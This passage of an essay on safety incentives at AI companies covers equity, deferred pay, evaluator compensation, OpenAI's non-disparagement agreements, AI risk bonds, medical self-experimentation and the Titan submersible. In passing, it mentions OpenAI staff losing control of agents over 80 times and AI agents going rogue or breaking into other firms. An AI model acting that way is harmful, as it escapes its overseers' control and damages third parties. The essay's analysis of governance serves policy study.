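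Salaries are small compared with shareholdings. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was offering staff software engineers a base salary of $320,000 to $405,000. If the share price rises by 1 percent, someone with the average shareholding gains $440,000, more than a year's base pay.

### What the shares put at risk

Staff who own shares have a lot to lose if the company's value falls, but harm to outsiders does not necessarily lower that value by much. Suppose an Anthropic model does $10 billion of damage. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so paying for all the damage would cost it two-thirds of 1 percent of its value, and the average employee would lose about $290,000. If the victims could not prove which model was responsible, the company might pay nothing, and its staff would then lose nothing. The share price could fall much further if investors sold because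 they feared new laws or lost customers, but that fall would depend on the company's prospects rather than on how much the victims had suffered.

Ordinary movements in the share price can easily outweigh a loss of $290,000. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. The average shareholding would have fallen from about $52 million towards $29 million in nine days.

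Anthropic's seven founders each own about $19.9 billion of shares and have pledged to give 80 percent to charity. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that they can withdraw the pledge and that its value depends on the share price. A founder who honours it will keep only $200,000 of each extra million, which weakens their financial motive to hurry and their fear of a fall in the share price equally. If they care about the charities, they still have a reason to want a higher price.

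### Does any of the pay depend on safety?

Most public details of Anthropic's executive pay come from the documents it filed for its share offering. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, received $18 million in 2025, mostly in shares and options. In 2026 the board gave him and his sister Daniela, the company's president, about 2.9 million restricted stock units each. These are promises of shares, worth roughly $240 million per person at the offer price.

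The units turn into shares in quarterly instalments over several years, as long as the Amodeis stay at the company, according to Gerut (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. KSL's *Exclusive-Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, a Reuters story, lists the share offering as another condition. Neither account mentions a condition about safety. On these terms, the Amodeis would lose some of their units after a dangerous release only if it led to their departure, though it could lower the value of all their shares.

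As a listed company, Anthropic must also follow the American clawback rule, which covers only pay that depends on financial results, such as profits or the share price. The rule would not apply to an award that depends on staying in the job, even if the company had to restate its accounts.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its public offering, describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, but that duty does not put anyone's pay at risk. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists indemnification among the contracts filed with the form, so the company has presumably promised to cover some of what its directors and officers could lose in court.

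Boards can attach unusual conditions to pay. SpaceX, which also develops AI, granted Elon Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards before it went public in June 2026. According to Gerut, both awards depend on the company's market value, and one also requires a human colony on Mars. A safety condition would be no more unusual than the Mars condition, and probably easier to judge.

Less information is available about OpenAI. Parekh (2026) wrote in the newsletter *AI* in October that OpenAI's share offering was likely in 2027. The company would then have to explain in its public filing how it pays its top executives and on what conditions.

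### How OpenAI used the power to cancel equity

OpenAI has already shown how a company can misuse the power to cancel pay. It gave employees units that entitled them to a share of its future profits. The units vested over time, which normally means employees have earned them and can keep them after leaving.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested units. Company documents gave them 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep the units, though some received paperwork that expired after seven days. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales that were their main chance to turn the units into cash.

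Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on the governance of advanced AI, left OpenAI that April because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign, and he estimated that the units he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

The day after the first report, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published 2023 documents bearing Altman's signature that gave the company broad powers over the equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise in return. That July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate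 whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators.

If Altman's account is right, OpenAI never cancelled any units. The threat could still keep people quiet, since few would risk most of their wealth to find out whether the company meant it. The people it silenced included some of those best placed to warn the public about OpenAI's models.

This is a serious problem for the proposal to cancel pay after safety failures, which would give companies another reason to withhold money from people who have left. The terms would have to list the grounds for cancellation and exclude criticism, reports to regulators and refusal to sign further agreements. Having an outside trustee hold the money would also help, because a company could not then stop paying and wait for a former employee to sue.

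### Should the people who assess the risks own shares?

Risk evaluators at AI companies test models and advise on whether they are safe to build or release. Like their colleagues, they usually receive much of their pay in shares. If an evaluator with $44 million of shares rightly delays a release and the share price drops by 1 percent, she loses $440,000. Some people who worry about AI risk therefore argue that companies should pay evaluators in cash.

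The cost of paying evaluators in cash instead of shares should not be an obstacle. If 50 evaluators each received $600,000 a year in shares, replacing those shares with cash would cost $30 million a year, and Anthropic raised $81 billion in its offering. The shares evaluators already own are a harder problem. Fore reports that Anthropic's staff, other than the founders, could sell up to 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading and another 35 percent after the company announced its 2026 results. An evaluator with the average holding would still have about $24 million in shares after selling all she could, so the company would need to let evaluators sell sooner or buy the shares from them.

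Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, concludes that, given how AI companies actually work, they should ideally pay evaluators in cash. The strongest objection he knows of is that an evaluator who loses money by raising an alarm is more credible, because her colleagues can see that she would not do it lightly. Paying her like everyone else may also lead them to see her as one of their own and be more willing to accept a decision that costs them money.

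Whether he is right depends largely on how managers respond to warnings. Suppose ten dangerous faults occur over several years. Evaluators paid in cash raise 20 alarms, ten of them justified. Evaluators with shares raise five, four of them justified. The evaluators with shares are more believable, but they miss six of the ten faults. Cash is clearly better if managers investigate every alarm, but shares might be better if managers ignore most alarms from evaluators with no money at stake.

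A company could avoid this choice by deciding in advance what it will do at each level of risk, so that an evaluator's estimate counts no matter how much she lost by giving it. Greenblatt agrees that this would be ideal but does not expect companies to do it.

Resigning can also make a warning credible. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit over safety in September 2026, about two months before the offering, and Nolan notes that his departure made headlines around the world. But if a company's most credible warnings come from people who are leaving, it loses the staff it most needs to check the next model.

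### When would deferred pay change a decision?

An executive might have $5 million of deferred pay that he would lose if one of the company's models caused a serious failure. If more testing would reduce the chance of that from 2 percent to 1 percent, the testing would be worth 1 percent of $5 million to him, or $50,000. But if he also owned $100 million of shares, and releasing the model sooner would raise their price by 1 percent, he would gain $1 million from the earlier release, 20 times what the testing is worth to him.

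Haste is profitable whenever *Sg > Dr*, where *S* is the value of the shares, *g* is the proportional rise in their price, *D* is the deferred pay and *r* is the extra chance of losing that pay through haste. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Value of care | Gain from haste |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $1 million |
| A failure would also halve the share price | $550,000 | $1 million |
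| The company defers $100 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Haste adds 20 percentage points to the risk | $1 million | $1 million |
| He would lose his shares as well as the deferred pay | $1.05 million | $1 million |
| He owns only $5 million of shares | $50,000 | $50,000 |

If a failure would halve the share price, the shares give their owner ten times as much reason to be careful as his deferred pay does, but even the two together are not enough. The deferred pay would have to be as large as the shareholding, or the shares would have to be at risk too. For one of Anthropic's founders, a 1 percent rise in the share price is worth about $199 million, which no plausible bonus could match.

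A board could make new share awards depend on safety, just as they now depend on staying at the company. It normally cannot take back shares that someone already owns, so founders would have to agree to put theirs at risk, or a law would have to require it.

Another approach is to bar executives from selling their shares for several years, which would reduce what they gain from rushing a release. If an early release raises the share price only until rivals catch up, within a year, an executive who cannot sell for three years gains little from being first. The ban would not work if an early release won customers for good, because the share price might then stay higher.

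Deferral would matter more to people without large shareholdings. A newly hired manager might have $500,000 in deferred pay and $1 million in shares. If rushing a release adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a failure and 1 percent to the share price, he expects to lose $25,000 in deferred pay and gain $10,000 on his shares. Deferral therefore tends to work best on the people with the least say over a release.

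### What should cancel the pay, and who should decide

If a company cancelled deferred pay only after a disaster, such as one that killed at least 100 people, few would dispute that the event had happened, but most executives would think it too unlikely to worry about. They would take the threat more seriously if smaller incidents also counted. But OpenAI's staff lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and if each recorded incident had cost them money, they would have had a strong reason to record fewer. As with Transocean's injury rate, a low count might then be a poor measure of the real danger.

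It would be safer to cancel an executive's deferred pay for concealing an incident, or for releasing a model without the tests the company had promised. An auditor could check both, and the executive could not excuse a skipped test by pointing out that nothing had gone wrong. But the company might then promise fewer tests, so someone outside it would have to set the minimum.

Whoever decides whether to cancel the pay should not lose money by doing so. Anthropic already applies this principle to the trust that elects most of its board, describing the trustees as "financially disinterested". But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and they have the most at stake in the share price.

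OpenAI's board came under that kind of pressure after it fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. He was back within days, with a new board. In their letter, the staff attacked the directors' competence, but the firing had also endangered a planned sale of staff units at a valuation of about $86 billion, and it is hard to know how much the money influenced them.

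Fan and Nguyen want the law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. Such a committee could rule on deferred pay, but it would need protection from the executives it might penalise, because a board is unlikely to cancel the pay of staff who can force it out in a week.

### Letting investors price the danger

Researchers have proposed AI risk bonds as a way for people who do not work for the developer to share the risk. They would resemble catastrophe bonds, which have moved billions of dollars of natural-disaster risk to investors since the 1990s. A developer would sell bonds whose terms describe a harmful event caused by its AI going rogue, meaning it departs from its stated goals or safety rules. A third party would hold the investors' money. If the event happened, some or all of the money would go to the victims. Otherwise the investors would get it back with interest.

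Investors would demand more interest from a developer they thought likely to fail. On a $1 billion bond that pays out in full after a failure, a 2 percent yearly chance of failure would add about $20 million a year in interest. If better safety cut that chance to 1 percent, the developer would save about $10 million a year, even if no disaster occurred. Investors would base their estimates on tests by accredited auditors.

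The proposal concerns companies, but a board could use the same event to cancel executives' deferred pay. Executives would find it harder to dismiss the danger, because investors would have put a price on it. If investors wanted an extra 5 percent a year to bear the risk, an executive who thought the chance of the event was close to zero would have to explain why investors disagreed.

Letting the developer write the definition creates a problem. The researchers prefer this because any fixed list of events would soon be out of date, and they expect investors to charge more if a definition is too vague or too narrow. They are probably right about vagueness. But investors lose money only if the event happens, so they should accept less interest when a narrow definition makes that almost impossible. A developer could get a low rate by describing a disaster that would never quite match its own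 failures. Executives whose pay depended on the same definition would have a second reason to keep it narrow.

Measurement is another problem, because the evidence of what an AI agent did is mostly in the developer's own logs. An earthquake bond, by contrast, can rely on seismographs that the buyer of protection does not control. Payouts can be slow even when the trigger uses outside data. The World Bank's pandemic bonds released money in April 2020, after the coronavirus had spread around the world.

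### How long to wait, and what happens to people who leave

If an AI company paid an executive $5 million of deferred pay in equal parts over four years, as British banks can with deferred bonuses, only $1.25 million would still be at risk in the final year. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of forfeiture would then be worth $12,500 to the executive. Paying the whole sum at the end would keep all $5 million at risk until then, though the executive would probably want higher pay for waiting.

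How long a company should defer pay also depends on the danger. Criminals may misuse a new model within weeks of its release. But a fault that passes from one model to the next may cause no serious harm for years, and by then several teams will have worked on the models. A longer deferral would let the company discover more of these failures before it pays out, but would also make it harder to decide whose pay to cancel.

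Pay penalties would make more sense if they covered only the people who can approve or stop a release and those who control training and security. Covering all 5,300 of Anthropic's employees would punish many who had no influence over the release. Evaluators are a difficult case. If they lost pay whenever a model they had cleared did harm, they would look harder for faults, but they might also object to almost everything, and they would have a reason to play down any failure they had missed.

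Executives should still risk losing deferred pay after they leave. Otherwise, they could approve a dangerous model and resign before the consequences appeared. But they should not lose the pay merely for leaving, because that penalises anyone who resigns in protest. Anthropic's restricted stock units have this drawback, since the holder must stay to receive them. Pay deferred for safety reasons could instead go to former staff on the original dates, unless a failure from their time at the company came to light. Anthropic also issues special voting shares to employees, and Rijo reports that anyone who joins a competitor loses them. The shares have no economic rights, so losing them costs the employee no money.

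A rival might offer to replace any shares or deferred pay that a new recruit lost. Britain has rules against this for banks, but an AI company acting alone could not stop its rivals from doing it.

### Harm that is too large or too late

If a disaster bankrupted the company, the executive would probably lose most of his deferred pay anyway, because it is only a promise from the company, and his shares would be nearly worthless. A rule that cancelled the deferred pay would therefore barely add to his fear of such a disaster, and would add nothing if he expected the disaster to kill him.

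The rule has more effect on failures the company survives, such as a break-in by its AI agents that harms other firms but hardly moves its own share price. Without the rule, the executive might lose no money over such a failure.

If harm appears ten years later, the executive will already have received the money and may have spent it. A clawback could recover some of it, but a court would have to connect the harm to a decision made several models earlier. Cancelling an executive's pay when the company skips tests avoids much of this difficulty, because an auditor can find out within weeks of a release whether the company ran them.

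## Doctors and scientists who experimented on themselves

Deferred pay puts an executive's money at risk, but doctors who try a drug or a germ on themselves risk their health or life, and they learn firsthand what it does. Medicine has the longest record of people using their own products first. That record includes several Nobel Prizes, a number of deaths, and brave experiments that led to the wrong answer.

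Lawrence Altman, a physician and medical columnist, told much of this history in his book *Who Goes First?* In a Daily Herald article, he says that self-experiment shows "a degree of altruism" and should reassure later patients. The Scientist's *Testing The Most Curious Subject* adds curiosity, convenience, desperation and belief in a hypothesis as motives. Karl Landsteiner discovered blood groups using his own blood and his associates', a choice that Radhakrishnan's *Self-experimentation* attributes to convenience and economy. The Indian medical service doubted Waldemar Haffkine's plague vaccine, so in 1897 he injected himself with three times the normal dose in front of students in Bombay to persuade people.

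### How many people tried it, and how many died

In *Self-Experimentation and Its Role in Medical Research*, Allen Weisse (2012) analysed 465 cases of self-experimentation from the two centuries after 1800, excluding 49 earlier ones. A third came from the United States, 15 percent from Germany and 13 percent from Britain. According to *Self-censorship* (Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025), he identified eight scientists who died as a direct result, which is less than 2 percent of the cases he analysed.

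Brabin and Brabin (2024), in *The relevance to medical science of doctors' self-challenge experiments with pathogens*, looked only at infections and found a higher death rate. They searched journals, libraries and a 2003 catalogue by Arsen Fiks, and listed about 180 experiments between 1767 and 2022, nearly all by doctors. They counted 11 deaths, about 6 percent. Infection is more dangerous than most of what researchers try on themselves, but the rate also depends on which deaths are included. One of the 11 was a Paris medical student who infected himself with syphilis and then killed himself.

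The true death rate could be higher than either figure, because nobody kept a register. Some deaths left little more than a short journal notice. *Death of Dr. C. K. Gregg* (1888) reports that a young Texas physician took his own life while testing cocaine on himself, probably because the drug had made him temporarily insane.

Self-experiments that failed are even more likely to go unrecorded. The Scientist notes that an unsuccessful self-experiment can endanger a researcher's reputation and funding, which gives the researcher good reason not to mention it. Suppose 200 doctors experiment on themselves and 100 get a useful result. If 80 of the successful doctors publish but only 20 of the others do, a historian relying on the published reports will find a success rate of 80 percent, when the real rate was 50 percent.

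### What Barry Marshall's infection proved

In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall, an Australian physician, suspected a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. He tried to infect piglets with it and failed, so in 1984, after an examination found his stomach healthy, he drank a culture of bacteria from a patient. He did not tell his hospital. Within days he was vomiting, and samples from his stomach then showed the bacteria and gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. He shared a Nobel Prize in 2005.

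One volunteer was enough for Marshall's experiment because sceptics doubted that the bacterium could infect and inflame a healthy stomach, and a single clear case proved that it could. Other doctors could examine the samples, so nobody had to rely on his account of how he felt. But he did not develop an ulcer. The proof that the bacterium causes ulcers came from patients whose ulcers did not return after antibiotics cleared the infection.

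In 1929 Werner Forssmann threaded a thin tube through a vein in his arm into his heart and took an X-ray to prove it. According to *First-in-human to proof-of-concept*, his employer dismissed him, though he later won a Nobel Prize. His survival refuted the belief that the procedure was always fatal, but could not show whether it would kill one patient in fifty.

### Yellow fever, from Stubbins Ffirth to Jesse Lazear

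Stubbins Ffirth, a medical student in Philadelphia, set out around 1802 to prove that yellow fever did not spread from person to person. He slept beside patients, swallowed their vomit, put it in his eyes and injected their blood into a vein. He stayed well and published his conclusion in 1804.

Ffirth was right that people do not catch yellow fever by touching a patient, but mosquitoes do carry the virus from one person's blood to another's. The virus is plentiful in the blood only during the first days of illness, so he probably took his samples too late.

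Repeating his experiment did not expose the mistake. Brabin and Brabin list eight doctors who risked their lives in this period by trying to give themselves yellow fever, but none of them tested mosquitoes. All four whose results survive stayed well. One of them, Nicolas Chervin, drank large amounts of a patient's vomit, and his report led to the end of French quarantine laws in 1828.

In 1900 the American army sent a commission under Walter Reed to Cuba to investigate yellow fever. Its members decided to test a local doctor's theory that mosquitoes spread the disease. They knew of no animal that could catch it. James Carroll, a member of the commission, let a mosquito that had fed on patients bite him, and he became severely ill. His colleague Jesse Lazear also let one feed on him, and died. A third member, Aristides Agramonte, took the same risk and stayed well.

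Lazear's death suggested that mosquitoes spread yellow fever but didn't prove it, because he worked among patients and might have caught the disease some other way. The commission settled the question with volunteers. Some slept for weeks in patients' filthy bedding, in a building that kept mosquitoes out, and none caught yellow fever. Most of those bitten by infected mosquitoes fell ill. Havana then began a campaign to kill its mosquitoes and was almost free of the disease within a year.

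That knowledge saved a great many lives, but people continued to die in the experiments. Clara Maass, an American nurse, died in 1901 after volunteering to be bitten by infected mosquitoes in Cuba, and the public reaction helped to end yellow fever experiments on people.

### Max von Pettenkofer and the cholera broth

Max von Pettenkofer was one of Germany's most respected public health experts. He believed the cholera bacterium could not cause serious disease without the right local conditions, so he saw little use in quarantine. His rival Robert Koch held that the bacterium itself was the cause. In 1892 Pettenkofer, then 73, obtained a culture from one of Koch's colleagues and swallowed it. His students had offered to do it for him, but he refused.

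Pettenkofer suffered only a mild illness and took this as support for his theory. His follower Rudolf Emmerich repeated the experiment and became much sicker. The same year, cholera killed more than 8,000 people in Hamburg. Pettenkofer kept his theory, but in 1900 Germany passed a law based on Koch's view.

Pettenkofer's mild case of cholera did not settle his dispute with Koch, because the severity of the infection varies from person to person. Age, earlier infections and stomach acid can all affect it, and doctors in 1892 knew little about immunity. Pettenkofer was partly right that the bacterium does not affect everyone equally, but he was wrong about what this meant for quarantine.

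Pettenkofer had accepted that he might die, so nobody could accuse him of carelessness about his own fate. Taleb and Sandis expect personal exposure to risk to remove people whose mistakes hurt them. But his mistake barely hurt him, and surviving it made him more confident.

### What a single volunteer can detect

Suppose a new vaccine seriously harms one person in a hundred. A researcher who takes it himself has a 99 percent chance of being unharmed, and may then conclude that it is safe. If each person's risk is *p*, the chance that *n* volunteers all escape harm is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the harm at least once, a researcher needs enough volunteers to bring that chance below 5 percent. This takes 299 volunteers if the vaccine harms one person in a hundred, and almost 3,000 if it harms one in a thousand.

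| Volunteers | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 harm at least once | Risk still plausible if all are unharmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | up to 95% |
| 3 | 3% | up to 63% |
| 10 | 10% | up to 26% |
| 100 | 63% | up to 3% |
| 299 | 95% | up to 1% |

The last column gives the risk per person at which the whole group would still have a one-in-twenty chance of escaping harm. By that standard, a single researcher staying healthy rules out only a harm that would affect nearly everyone.

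Self-testing works much better when the harm is common. In 1904, three American doctors swallowed a typhoid vaccine that accidentally contained live bacteria. Two of them caught typhoid, which clearly showed that the vaccine was dangerous. The third, Carroll, who had survived yellow fever in Cuba, stayed well. If he had tested the vaccine alone, he would have had no reason to suspect it was unsafe.

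The volunteers also have to resemble the people who will use the product. John Kolmer and Maurice Brodie each took their own polio vaccines in the 1930s without ill effect, but some of the children who later received the vaccines developed polio. Adults were more likely than children to be immune already from earlier exposure to the virus. Similarly, staff who test their company's new AI model may use it very differently from the public.

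A harm can also appear without anyone recognising its cause. A volunteer who gets a headache after taking a drug cannot tell whether he would have had one anyway. Researchers normally deal with this by comparing people who took the drug with similar people who did not. Without such a comparison, the surgeon John Hunter, who is thought to have infected himself in 1767, drew the wrong conclusion. He used pus from a patient with gonorrhoea who probably also had syphilis, and when he developed syphilis himself, he concluded that the two were the same disease.

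A researcher who tests a drug on himself usually wants a particular result. He also knows what he took, so he may overlook a symptom or imagine an improvement. In a good trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who received the real drug. A self-experimenter can reduce the problem by asking a colleague to prepare real and dummy doses that look identical and to reveal the order afterwards. This works for a headache pill, which he can take repeatedly, but not for an infection that he can catch only once.

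Self-testing is more useful for noticing effects that nobody thought to look for. Hurley, in *Hektoen International*, describes a Danish drug company, Medicinalco, whose pharmacologists routinely tested new drugs on themselves in the 1940s and called themselves the "Death Battalion". While testing a drug called disulfiram, the research director, Erik Jacobsen, felt unwell after his lunchtime beer. A colleague, Jens Hald, had a similar experience. Doctors now use the drug to treat alcohol dependence. A trial that looked only for expected effects might have missed the reaction with alcohol, because participants would not necessarily have been drinking.

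Rebecca Dresser notes in *Personal knowledge and study participation* that taking part in studies once taught scientists things that helped them plan later ones. For example, a researcher who has spent two hours in a scanner may realise that patients will not lie still for that long.

### Does going first justify risking other people?

Tom Rivers, a leading American virologist, said that if someone offered him an untried vaccine, he would ask whether they had taken it themselves, and tell them to go to hell if they hadn't. Reed similarly said the best justification for experimenting on others was "to submit to the same risk of inoculation ourselves". But he did not let the mosquitoes bite him, possibly because his superior had advised or ordered him not to.

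American judges issued *The Nuremberg Code* in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. Its Article 5 forbids experiments where there is reason to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects".

Annas (2010), in *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code*, traces the Code's exception for self-experimentation to courtroom tactics. The prosecution worried that the Nazi doctors would defend themselves by arguing that Reed's experiments had also knowingly risked lives. Leo Alexander, a doctor who advised the prosecution, even wanted the Code to mention Reed by name. Annas thinks the judges should have left the exception out. He argues that if an experiment is likely to kill some of its subjects, the researcher's participation does not help justify it.

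This seems right as far as permission is concerned. The volunteer's risk is no smaller because the researcher took it too, and the researcher can hope for fame if the experiment succeeds. Still, a researcher who is willing to go first is probably not hiding a danger he knows about. But Kolmer and Brodie were presumably sincere too, and sincere confidence doesn't prove that something is safe. Stockton Rush was also confident in his submersible when he took paying passengers down in it.

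Testing a treatment on themselves first can make researchers too willing to expose others. In 1916 the French bacteriologist Charles Nicolle tried an experimental typhus preparation on himself and stayed well. He then gave it to children, and they caught typhus. In Spain, Jaime Ferrán tried his own cholera vaccine in 1885 and survived, then gave it to thousands of people. The vaccine still contained live bacteria, and some of the recipients died.

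Some people who go first are not free to refuse. Weisse notes that vaccine developers were expected to inoculate their families and colleagues as well as themselves. A junior researcher may find it hard to say no when the head of the laboratory has already volunteered. Pugh and colleagues accept that a person experimenting alone cannot exploit himself, but they see a stronger need for formal consent when he is part of a team.

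Long before Nuremberg, some doctors disapproved of risky experiments, even on oneself. The 1886 editorial *No Right to Trifle with Human Life* calls a man who injects himself with an unknown disease "a fool, albeit a noble one".

### How review boards treat it now

Self-experiments became much less common in the second half of the twentieth century. The medical magazine Proto (2017) links the decline partly to the Nazi experiments, which drew attention to the rights of research subjects. Statisticians also came to expect large samples, and new laboratory methods let researchers study a germ without infecting themselves.

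Today the rules vary by institution. Many universities require researchers to get approval before experimenting on themselves, according to *Ethical considerations for researchers developing and testing minimal-risk devices*, and a committee is likely to object that one subject is too few. Weisse wrote to review boards and learned that some might refuse to approve any self-experiment. Others regard self-experiments as outside their responsibility.

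Annas would require a committee to approve any experiment with more than one participant, even if all the participants are researchers. He discusses three Danish doctors who tested whether alcohol can enter their bodies through their feet. They reasonably believed they were in no danger, but he thinks a committee should have confirmed this, since a small change to the plan, such as putting the alcohol in their eyes, could have made it dangerous. He sees no need for review when someone experiments only on himself, because he does not regard that as research.

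Journals have to decide what to do with the results of self-experiments. In *Severe experimental folate deficiency in a human subject*, a researcher who had deliberately become deficient in folate had to explain why it was ethical to publish without a committee's approval. Part of the answer was that a psychiatrist had assessed the researcher beforehand and found no reason to doubt the decision.

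### Beata Halassy and the dispute over publishing

The best-known recent case is Beata Halassy, a Croatian virologist. In 2020 her breast cancer returned for the second time and spread into the chest muscle. She told her oncologist she would inject the tumour with two viruses she had grown in her laboratory, first a measles vaccine strain and then a virus that causes flu-like symptoms at worst. Viruses like these can infect and kill cancer cells. Her oncologist agreed to monitor her and to step in with standard treatment if the cancer advanced.

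The tumour shrank over two months and came away from the muscle and skin, and surgeons then removed it. She had been free of cancer for 45 months when her report appeared in 2024. The shrinkage is fairly good evidence that the viruses affected the tumour, because it happened before the operation. Her long remission is weaker evidence, since she also had surgery and further drug treatment.

More than a dozen journals had rejected the report, mostly because of ethical concerns about self-experimentation, according to Business Today's *This scientist cured her cancer with experimental vaccine* (2024). Her institution's review board had said the report needed no ethics review because she had experimented on herself. Worldcrunch's *I Cured My Own Breast Cancer* takes the view that no ethics committee would have approved the study.

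Critics feared that other patients would copy her and delay treatments that work. Few patients could grow a virus safely or find an oncologist willing to monitor them. She also warns in her report that self-treatment with viruses should not be anyone's first approach to cancer.

Pugh and colleagues separate whether Halassy was entitled to treat herself from whether a journal should publish the result. A free society may let people take large risks with their own bodies, but publishing affects others. They say editors should ask whether the person understood the risk, whether it was as small as possible and worth taking, and whether it endangered anyone else. They think Halassy's report passes, although she used viruses of a lower grade than hospitals would require and her report does not explain why. They recommend that people who expect to publish seek a review beforehand, provided it is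 quick enough that a patient doesn't lose the chance of treatment.

Halassy also differed from Marshall and Lazear, who were healthy when they began. She had a life-threatening disease and few other options, so the treatment offered her a possible benefit as well as a risk. *Self-Experiment Rebooted. Historical and Ethical notes* argues that her case has more in common with patients who try experimental therapies on themselves outside the rules.

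Refusing to publish such cases would not stop desperate patients from trying, and doctors would know even less about how often the attempts fail. But if journals publish only the successes, readers will overestimate their own chances. Editors could ask self-experimenters to register their plans before they start, so that there would be a record of those who died before they could report their results.

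## The Titan submersible and the argument from shared danger

Stockton Rush risked his life on his own invention, as the self-experimenting doctors did. He ran OceanGate, a company in Washington State that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, and was the main pilot of its submersible, the *Titan*. On 18 June 2023 its hull collapsed more than 3,300 metres down in the North Atlantic. Rush died with Hamish Harding, Shahzada Dawood, Dawood's 19-year-old son Suleman, and Paul-Henri Nargeolet, a French expert on the wreck.

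Stockton Rush risked his own life by diving in the *Titan*, and he kept doing so after several people had warned him that it was dangerous. His case is evidence against the argument, which some people make, that AI developers need no further reason to be careful because an AI catastrophe would kill them too.

### How OceanGate built and tested the hull

Deep-diving submersibles usually have hulls of steel or titanium. Rush chose lighter carbon fibre for the *Titan*'s main cylinder so that the company could hire ordinary ships to carry the vessel. Carbon fibre hulls consist of many thin layers stuck together. If the layers separate (delamination), the hull loses strength, and the damage may be invisible from outside.

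OceanGate originally wanted a hull that could dive to 6,000 metres and would not fail at depths of less than 13,500 metres. A contractor calculated that its design would survive to about 13,200 metres. In 2016 a one-third-scale model imploded at about 4,200 metres, not much deeper than the wreck of the *Titanic*, which lies at roughly 3,800.

Private bodies called classification societies review a vessel's design, watch its tests and inspect it regularly. OceanGate planned to have the *Titan* classed but gave up in 2018. Rush told a fellow submersible specialist that classing the vessel was "too expensive" and "not doable", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025). He was still complaining about certifying agencies in 2022, according to *OceanGate CEO called certifying agencies for submersibles ‘over-the-top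 in their rules’* (Mollman, 2023).

In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the first full-size hull. He listed 26 components that needed attention and reported visible delamination in the ends cut off the cylinder. BBC News' *Boss of Titan sub firm said* quotes Rush as replying at a meeting the next day that "I have no desire to die" and reports that he said diving in the *Titan* would be one of the safest things he ever did. OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later. He complained to OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, and the company sued him. OSHA had a backlog and never began investigating, and he dropped the complaint that December.

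The same month, Rush took the hull down to 3,939 metres alone. The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) says the sensors each detected 153 noises that could have come from damage to the hull, but OceanGate announced the dive had validated its engineering. In April 2019 the owner of another submersible joined Rush on a deep dive, heard cracks like gunshots, and warned him that part of the hull was probably failing. A pilot found a large crack the following month. The engineering director refused to approve that summer's trip to the *Titanic*, and OceanGate fired him too. The company told customers the trip was cancelled because the support ship had withdrawn.

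After further tests, OceanGate scrapped the hull and designed another. One scale model of the new design imploded at 2,800 metres, and the company stopped testing a second at 2,500 metres because it was about to fail. OceanGate then changed the way it made the cylinder and built the full-size version. In 2021 it tested this hull in a pressure chamber at a simulated depth of 4,200 metres, about 9 percent deeper than the wreck. The hull had therefore had some testing, but nobody had established how much pressure would break it or how many dives it could survive.

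### The bang on dive 80

The *Titan* reached the depth of the wreck 13 times in 2021 and 2022. On 15 July 2022, during OceanGate's dive 80, people inside heard a loud bang as the vessel rose towards the surface. Passengers were told the hull had shifted in its metal frame. Rush looked at the sensor data and told his engineering director, "Let's dive again and see what happens". The *Titan* made three more deep dives that month.

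The bang probably came from the hull delaminating. Gauges on the hull's inner surface measured how much it deformed under pressure, and their readings changed after dive 80. OceanGate missed the change because it plotted the readings against time, and the US Coast Guard found that plotting them against depth would have made it clear. The hull had also become noisy again after a quiet period in 2021, which was the warning sign Rush had told people to expect. A contractor who raised safety concerns, including the bang, was told she lacked "an explorer mindset" and sent home early.

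OceanGate then left the *Titan* outdoors in Newfoundland for six months, through repeated freezing and thawing. A storage company had offered to cover it for $1,750 but reportedly got no answer. In 2023 OceanGate hired a cheaper ship, which towed the submersible almost 3,000 nautical miles on a floating platform. Rush left the engineering director's post empty, so there was no director to refuse approval for the season's dives. Days before the last dive, a problem with the platform threw Rush against a bulkhead and left a passenger hanging upside down. Fortune (2024) reports that the witness who described this to investigators did not know whether anyone had inspected the hull afterwards.

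The dive on 18 June was the first deep one of the year. Just over an hour and a half into the descent, the crew of the *Titan* reported dropping two weights, a routine step to slow down. The hull collapsed seconds later. People on the support ship heard a bang but did not realise what it was. Searchers found the wreckage four days later.

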